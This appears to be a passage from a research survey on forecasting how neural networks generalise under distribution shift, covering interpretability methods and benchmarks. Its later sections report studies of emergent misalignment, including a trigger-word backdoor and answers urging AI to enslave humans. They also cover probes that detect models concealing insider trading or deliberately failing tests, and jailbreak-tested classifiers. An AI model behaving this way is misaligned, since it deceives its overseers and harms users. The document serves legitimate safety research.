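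They compared this method, counterfactual simulation, with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained on the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
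| Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Another currency format, in questions about prices | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Other worked examples, in questions about facts | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. A good score on source data can be misleading. On the price questions, the probe scored 0.955 on familiar prompts, better than counterfactual simulation's 0.907, but fell to 0.63 when only the currency format changed. Counterfactual simulation needs a mechanism that someone has already identified. Its advantage was small on multiple-choice questions about many subjects, where researchers know little about the mechanism beyond how the model chooses an option.

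The measured results of the two papers do not conflict, because Huang and colleagues found only that features with a causal role are better predictors on average. They also report exceptions. Some features in early layers have strong causal effects but predict errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right. Li and colleagues found the opposite kind of exception, features that predict behaviour but don't help produce it.

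The two methods also use different information. Counterfactual simulation runs the model on each new prompt and checks whether a known mechanism still works there. Li and colleagues' forecast uses no new inputs, so it needs only a trace that tends to accompany one of the rules.

Huang and colleagues make a stronger, contested claim that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. The question-formation heads are a better counterexample than the sign-matching heads, because removing them changes nothing. But they predict behaviour only moderately well, and backup circuits may hide their effect. The sign-matching heads are not a clear counterexample, because a head that interferes with a rule has a causal effect.

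### Scores from shared circuits

Two papers from September 2026 test whether a network generalises better when it uses the same circuit on different kinds of input. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on the same sums written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

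The circuit for each format is the 1% of feed-forward units that most affect the model's answer. On average, the circuit for digits shares about 25% of its units with the English circuit, 14% with the Spanish and 13% with the Italian, whereas random sets would share 1%. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the result for Italian was not statistically significant. These figures are rough because there were only 13 models, and the 95% interval for the English correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.92.

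On single problems, failure is easier to predict than success. The model almost always gets a problem written in words wrong if the problem barely engages the circuit for digits, but it may still fail for other reasons when the circuit is strongly engaged. The method can predict errors without the correct answers. So can a measure of the model's uncertainty, which did about as well in English and better in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues have no theory of when the relationship should hold, and they call their result statistical prediction rather than a formal guarantee.

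In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) trained 48 vision models on three styles of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested them on a fourth. They gave a model a high score if its circuit for each class (dogs, say) was similar across the training styles and different from its circuits for other classes. The ranking of models by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on the fourth style, compared with 0.73 for the ranking by validation accuracy.

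They also offer a theorem that the ranking becomes exactly right as the number of styles grows. But the theorem assumes nearly the same thing, that a more accurate model always has a higher average score over all possible styles. It adds only that the average over a sample of styles approaches the average over all of them. Another part of the argument requires a good score to distinguish two models that compute the same function through different circuits. Such models give the same answer to every input, so distinguishing them cannot improve a forecast of accuracy. The evidence for the score therefore comes from the experiment, which averages the score over only three training styles.

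### Scores from the shape of activations

Other researchers measure how a network's activations are spread out instead of analysing its circuits. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) found that networks transfer less well to new classes of image if their activations for each familiar class occupy few dimensions. They tested transfer by training a new final classifier on labelled images of the new classes, so the measure predicts how useful the network's features are rather than how a finished network will behave.

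They then used the measure to predict which of two published sets of weights for the same architecture would transfer better. Across 14 architectures and nine datasets, 92 of 126 predictions were right (73%). In a slightly larger comparison, picking the set with higher accuracy on the original classes was right only 37% of the time. However, they predicted that the older weights would transfer better for 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the older weights would have been right 85 of the 126 times. For the two largest vision transformers, only 5 of 18 predictions were right.

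The kind of shift also matters. Chou and colleagues report that the geometric pattern does not hold for corrupted versions of familiar images, such as noisy or pixelated ones, and that ordinary test accuracy is the best predictor there. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, do predict accuracy on corrupted images from geometry, but they use different measures, based on graphs that link neighbouring activations. *Neural Coherence* (2025) reports a more serious instability. A statistic that rises with target accuracy in one setting can fall as accuracy rises in another, so anyone who applied the first setting's rule to the second would choose the worst network.

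### What an error rate over many networks covers

Suppose someone trains a new three-layer network on the bracket task and finds a hierarchical head. If the training resembles that of the 180 networks, the results of Li and colleagues support a forecast that the network has learned nesting, with an error rate of around 4%. But a network counts as having learned nesting if it rejects more than half of the new strings, so even a network that fits the forecast could wrongly accept almost half of them.

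Testing more networks would make the forecast more precise, but it would still apply only to networks from the same training process. Networks that break the forecast would also have the head, so finding the head in one network would not show that the forecast holds for it. Under a different training process, the error rate could be anything. Changing only depth and weight decay produced the drop from 0.85 to 0.73 on unfamiliar settings.

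If someone can produce the new strings, testing the network on them is better than forecasting its behaviour from its internals, because a few hundred strings are enough for a useful bound on its error. A forecast from internals is most valuable when nobody has thought of the inputs that matter, but measuring how often the forecast is wrong requires testing other networks on those same inputs.

### Simplified models that diverge from the original

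Researchers often interpret a simplified version of a network, so their predictions may hold for that version but not for the network itself. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed how this happens in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The second layer finds the most recent unclosed bracket by comparing nesting depths.

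Friedman and colleagues simplified the model by keeping the few most important dimensions of the numbers that determine this layer's attention, as researchers often do to visualise those numbers. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. With eight dimensions, it still failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

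The compressed version seems to keep coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose the finer distinctions needed for unfamiliar strings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the same effect in a small network that computes one easy and one hard feature. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly when only the top two dimensions were kept, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

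A simplified model can also predict the original poorly because it generalises better. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the bracket it weighted most heavily, the result matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The circuits from Anani and colleagues that outperformed the full network on shifted images would also mislead anyone using them to predict the network's performance.

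The problem also appeared in four-layer transformers trained on Java code, whose simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages than on Java. The largest gap came from simplifying an attention head that seems to copy names used earlier in the code. When Friedman and colleagues simplified this head, the model's predictions of repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in an unseen language. Deeper nesting in Java produced no such gap, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues.

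Later work found similar failures in circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other in only 43 pairs. One task lists objects and the boxes that hold them, then asks what a certain box contains. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

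Rai and colleagues also mixed two unrelated tasks in one dataset. Standard methods returned a single circuit that scored well on both tasks, although the circuit for each task alone did not work on the other task. A circuit can therefore score well without being a single mechanism, and the score doesn't indicate which inputs would separate its parts.

The usual faithfulness scores can rank the worse of two circuits higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size by how faithfully they reproduced the network, then checked their behaviour on held-out data. In a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of comparisons when activations were replaced with those from other inputs, and in 53.4% when they were set to zero.

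Simplified versions of large language models usually rely on sparse autoencoders or transcoders. Both use only a few active features at a time, but a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder imitates a multi-layer perceptron. Barez and colleagues ask whether a model has passed a safety test if researchers find no "deception circuit" in its simplified version. The simplified version may have lost the circuit, or it may contain circuits that the model lacks.

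Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how stable these features are in five model families. They replaced one word with a synonym and checked how many of the 20 most active features remained in the top 20. In the worst layer, about 16 remained for GPT-2's transcoder but only about 8 for its autoencoder. After a full paraphrase, about 2 of the autoencoder's features remained. Some of this change comes from the models themselves, since a single synonym changed the predicted next word 21% of the time.

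Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier to bound the difference between a stand-in and the original layer for every input in a region around a sentence. In GPT-2 the gap was substantial in every layer and larger in later ones. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bound in its objective cut the proven gap by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay the same throughout the region. These proofs treat each layer separately because the verifier cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

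## Large models under real changes of distribution

No theorem covers how a large network performs under real changes of distribution, so researchers train many models, or collect existing ones, and measure their performance on new data. Image classifiers have been studied this way the longest.

### Target accuracy often follows source accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared source and target accuracy for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They put both accuracies on a probit scale, which converts each one into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The models then lay almost exactly on a straight line for many changes of distribution. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on the CIFAR-10 image set and tested on a newly collected imitation of it, and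 0.984 for models tested on satellite images from later years than their training images. Training a model for longer, giving it more source data or changing its size moved it along the line and hardly ever off it.

The line relating target accuracy to source accuracy usually lies below equal accuracy. If it passes through the origin on probit-scaled axes with a slope of 0.7, a source accuracy of 95% corresponds to a target accuracy of 87.5%, and 99% to 94.8%. Source error then predicts target error even though the two differ considerably. The domain-adaptation bound cannot account for this pattern, because it makes target error predictable only by keeping it close to source error.

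Miller and colleagues proved an approximately linear relation between the probits of source and target accuracy in a simple model, where two classes are round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α and their spread by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the probit of target accuracy is then α/γ times the probit of source accuracy, with an error that shrinks as 1/√d. The proof assumes that the random direction is independent of the classifier. The relation can fail if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the shift to reduce their accuracy.

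Some real shifts also lack a linear relation between source and target accuracy. Models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. With plain Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. The theory predicts this difference, but nobody has a test that identifies, before target labels are available, which real shifts will have a linear relation.

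Results on tabular data are similar to those on images. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, such as predicting hospital readmission or loan repayment, and found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy. A well-tuned standard model lost between 1.25 percentage points of accuracy, when predicting income in a new region, and 34.5, when predicting students' answers at new schools. Source accuracy and the change in label frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy, but only after the fact, because the change in label frequencies is calculated from target labels.

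### Exceptions that an average can hide

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models with higher source accuracy did worse on the target. Researchers commonly keep the model with the best source accuracy, which on such data means discarding models that do better on the target.

One cause is mislabelled training data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment on coloured handwritten digits, in which colour predicts the label less well in the test data than in training. Source and target accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were wrong and the models trained long enough to fit them. Stopping training early restored the usual pattern, in which both rise together.

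Source and target accuracy may also be positively correlated across models over a whole target set but negatively correlated over most of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched target sets for examples on which models with better source accuracy had worse target accuracy. They used some models for the search and others to measure the final correlation. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 (77%).

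These figures are compatible. Suppose a new model raises source accuracy from 80% to 85%. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 69% on 77% of the target images and rises from 50% to 70% on the rest. Overall target accuracy then rises from 65% to 69%, although accuracy is slightly lower on most of the images. In the X-ray data, models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs and on patients with an enlarged central chest.

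The search could choose any examples that made the correlation negative, so it is unsurprising that it found such a subset. The subset's size is more informative, and it varies. In a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest clearly negative subset contained only 6% of the target images. Random subsets kept the positive trend and the hardest images showed almost no trend, so difficulty alone does not explain the result.

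*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most leading benchmarks are unsuited to testing whether models rely on misleading cues. If a cue that helps in training never becomes harmful in the test data, relying on it doesn't lower a model's test accuracy. On this view, the linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy partly reflects which shifts researchers chose to study.

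### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the two-bit example, several rules fit the source data perfectly. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that ordinary training on real data has the same ambiguity. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned (trained further) 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

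| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Unusual views and settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on source images, and source accuracy did not usefully predict which copy would do well. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of source images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Using more data and a larger model raised every score but did not remove the variation.

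This is consistent with the line, because models whose source accuracy ranges from 20% to 95% can follow a clear trend even when models within a tenth of a point of each other scatter around it. But a buyer choosing between two good models is usually comparing models with nearly the same source accuracy.

The same thing happened when D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched the true frequencies about equally well. Their calibration differed markedly on a fifth camera type, which tests on the first four would not have revealed.

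### How invariance methods compare with plain training

Methods such as IRM try to exploit differences between training environments, but theorists have shown that this can require more environments than are available. In practice, they have rarely beaten plain training, which pools the data from all the environments and minimises the average error.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared plain training with eight specialised methods, using the same networks, data and amount of tuning for each. After 45,900 training runs on seven image datasets, plain training did as well as the best specialised method. It also beat the best published results, partly because it used a larger network than most earlier work. On a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, for example, its accuracy was 85.7%, against a previous best of 84.5%. Gulrajani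 and Lopez-Paz also found that results depend heavily on how researchers choose settings. Tuning on labelled target data would use the test answers, while tuning on source data assumes that the target data is similar.

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications, found that IRM and two other methods generally failed to improve on plain training. Two of the three classified online comments well, but only because the software happened to give extra weight to comments about minority groups. No method consistently beat the standard ones on Gardner and colleagues' tabular datasets either.

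There are two possible explanations. The methods may be unable to find the stable features from a few environments, as the theory of IRM suggests. Or the benchmarks may contain no shift that makes unstable features less accurate, in which case an invariant rule would have no advantage. The evidence so far does not distinguish well between the two. It does show that the label "invariant" is no reason to expect a training method to be more accurate on images from a new hospital.

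### Predicting accuracy without target labels

Someone with a trained model and unlabelled target data could try to estimate the model's accuracy on that data. A simple method, ATC, uses the model's confidence. If source accuracy is 90%, ATC picks the confidence threshold that 90% of source inputs exceed. If only 75% of target inputs exceed that threshold, it predicts 75% target accuracy. Another method uses agreement between models. Where models' source and target accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to follow the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels.

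*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such predictors on 29 target datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each predictor ranked the models by true target accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is a fully reversed ranking. COTT, in the table, compares a model's predictions on the target with label frequencies in the source.

| Target data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Predictors above 0.7, out of ten |
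|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| New backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| New wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Researchers had mostly tested such predictors on artificial corruptions, where they work best. The last two rows are groups that the training data misrepresent. Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so models confidently label blond men as not blond, which makes confidence a poor guide to accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement between models also tracks accuracy less closely when the models share a misleading cue. When Yu and colleagues split a dataset by object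 category, without a misleading cue, the predictors worked about as well as usual.

The one predictor that succeeded on CheXpert scored 0.78 there and −0.85 on online comments. A user would need target labels to know which case applied. The disagreement-based bounds also depend on assumptions that cannot be checked without target labels, but those assumptions are explicit.

### Emergent misalignment

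Fine-tuning can change a language model's behaviour on inputs far from the fine-tuning data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics, people or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers.

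On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some recommended dangerous acts, and others argued that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same in the latter case, so the model must have responded to what the code implied about the assistant's intentions. In another version, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger word. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without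 it.

In this report's terms, the source distribution was coding requests and the target distribution was everything else people ask. "Write insecure code" and "behave maliciously" both fit the fine-tuning data, and the loss on that data doesn't distinguish them. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, also produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice, at rates of up to 40% and in models with as few as half a billion weights.

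### What changed inside the models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. A few features had become much more active. The most important, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to morally dubious characters in text. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was also enough to restore the model's alignment.

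In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a single direction linked to misalignment in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. They computed it by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Removing this direction suppressed misalignment both in the fine-tuned model they took it from and in versions fine-tuned on other data, so separate training runs had produced much the same internal change.

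*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 paper from the same group, examined why training produces the broad solution when a narrow one exists. The researchers obtained a model that gave bad advice on one subject and behaved normally elsewhere, but only by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The broad solution reached a lower loss than this narrow one and was more stable under random changes to the weights. Singular learning theory suggests that training would favour a solution with that kind of stability, though nobody derived the result from the theory.

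None of this work predicted the phenomenon. Betley and colleagues' results surprised the experts they surveyed before publication, and explanations based on the models' internals came months later. Researchers have since made more limited predictions. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25% or more. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) could forecast which datasets would strengthen a trait such as "evil" using only the original model. They computed a direction for the trait and measured how far a proposed training set's answers lay along it.

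An engineer can now screen fine-tuning data for a dangerous trait, but only if someone has already named the trait, and before 2025 nobody had thought to check a dataset of code for malice. As with any ablation, removing a direction does not rule out other mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders on shifted data

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, using learned weights, and gives a warning if the sum exceeds a threshold. Running it alongside the model takes almost no extra compute. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest text, then tested them on scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B conceals insider trading or deliberately fails a test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught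 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

That is good generalisation, but the probe's usefulness depends on how common deception is. Label shift alone can therefore make it less useful, even if its error rates stay the same. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, then among a million answers the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct.

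Many researchers expected sparse autoencoders to help probes cope with changes of distribution, because a probe built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental cues. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on shifted data that included jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

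- Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the shifted data.
- A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data well.
- Probes on about 20 features did well on new source data and distinctly worse on the shifted data.
- Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed about half of the gap.

Linear probes also did worse on the shifted data when applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost information that the probes needed. As a result, the team gave lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

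*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion on 113 classification datasets. Probes on autoencoder features beat the baselines on some datasets, but adding them to the methods a researcher could choose from brought no consistent gain. The probes did worse than the baselines when the distribution changed. Both papers concern detecting a property that someone has already defined and labelled. An autoencoder may still be useful for finding an unexpected property, as when OpenAI found the toxic persona.

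*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google, reports that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. If a probe averages its score over all the tokens, a harmful request of 200 tokens that fills a short prompt makes up only 1% of a 20,000-token document, so its signal nearly vanishes. Taking the highest score instead keeps the signal but creates more chances for a false alarm. New probe designs dealt with length, but good performance on other shifts, such as long conversations and deliberate attacks, also required varied training data. Google now uses such probes in Gemini, and the paper recommends passing doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate classifier.

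Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines linear probes with separate classifiers and refused 0.05% of real traffic. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it. Their attempts provide strong evidence about the attacks that people of that skill can find in that time, and engineers can repeat the test when attackers improve.

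### Whether a mechanism carries over to another model

An explanation of one model would be more useful if it also held for others. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe the universality hypothesis, that similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes several senses in which two models can have "the same circuit". Their components may do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit in similar layers, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. A claim about one model may hold for another in some of these senses but not in others.

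Trott tested two of them by looking at attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in four sizes of Pythia model with nine random seeds each. In every size, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens out of 300 billion. A single curve for all the models explained 95% of the variation in the pattern's strength at each point in training. Larger models developed the pattern somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between sizes, so a researcher could not find one in a new model by looking in the same place.

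This is close to the easiest possible case, because the behaviour is simple and useful to any language model and all the models learned from the same data. An attention pattern also does not prove what a head does. Results elsewhere are mixed. The misalignment direction worked across fine-tuned versions of one base model, but Sun and Toneva found little similarity between GPT-2 and Pythia models on the same sentence task. Even within one model, the circuit can change with the dataset, and Cirillo and colleagues note that it can also change with small adjustments to the threshold for including components.

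An explanation of one model is therefore a good source of hypotheses about a new one. To use it in a guarantee, researchers would have to check it again on the new model's weights, and the guarantee would then no longer depend on the old model.

### What engineers use in place of a guarantee

The most reliable substitute for a theoretical guarantee is to test the model on labelled examples from the setting where people will use it, although the result holds only until conditions change again. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding stress tests for particular requirements, such as equal accuracy across skin types. Reporting results separately for each group also protects against the averaging that Salaudeen and colleagues describe.

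Where target labels are scarce, engineers hold out one hospital or region during training and use it to estimate how the model will perform at a new one. They also run monitors during use. Some monitors flag unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers and found that this detection improved with source accuracy only up to about 76%, then declined very slightly. Other monitors rely on the model's confidence, which varies in reliability. In Huang and colleagues' tests on a language model, one standard confidence score distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a success rate between 0.49, no better than chance, and 0.93, depending on how the prompts had changed.

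None of these practices supplies the quantities that the theorems need:

| Quantity | Why engineers cannot measure it |
|---|---|
| Largest density ratio, w | It requires the probability of single images or texts under both distributions |
| Joint error of the best rule, λ | It requires target labels |
| Disagreement with the correct rule, Δ(h, f) | It requires target labels |
| Features that the correct rule uses | It requires knowing the correct rule |
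| Number of misleading features, for IRM | It requires a list of everything that varies with the label |

The remaining term of the domain-adaptation bound, D, requires no labels, but for large networks it is usually too large to be useful. If some network in H can distinguish the old hospital's slides from the new one's, a rule that always outputs "old" will disagree with it on almost no source slides and almost all target slides. D is then close to 1 and the bound is vacuous.

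For language models, engineers cannot even sample the target distribution in advance, because users and attackers change their prompts in response to the model. They can test a fine-tuned model on questions far from its training data, and this works well when the fault is common. If 20% of answers are misaligned, a sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one. Testing is less reliable for the model with the trigger word. If 0.1% of its answers are misaligned without the trigger, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none, yet the model would still misbehave in about half of its answers to anyone who used the trigger.
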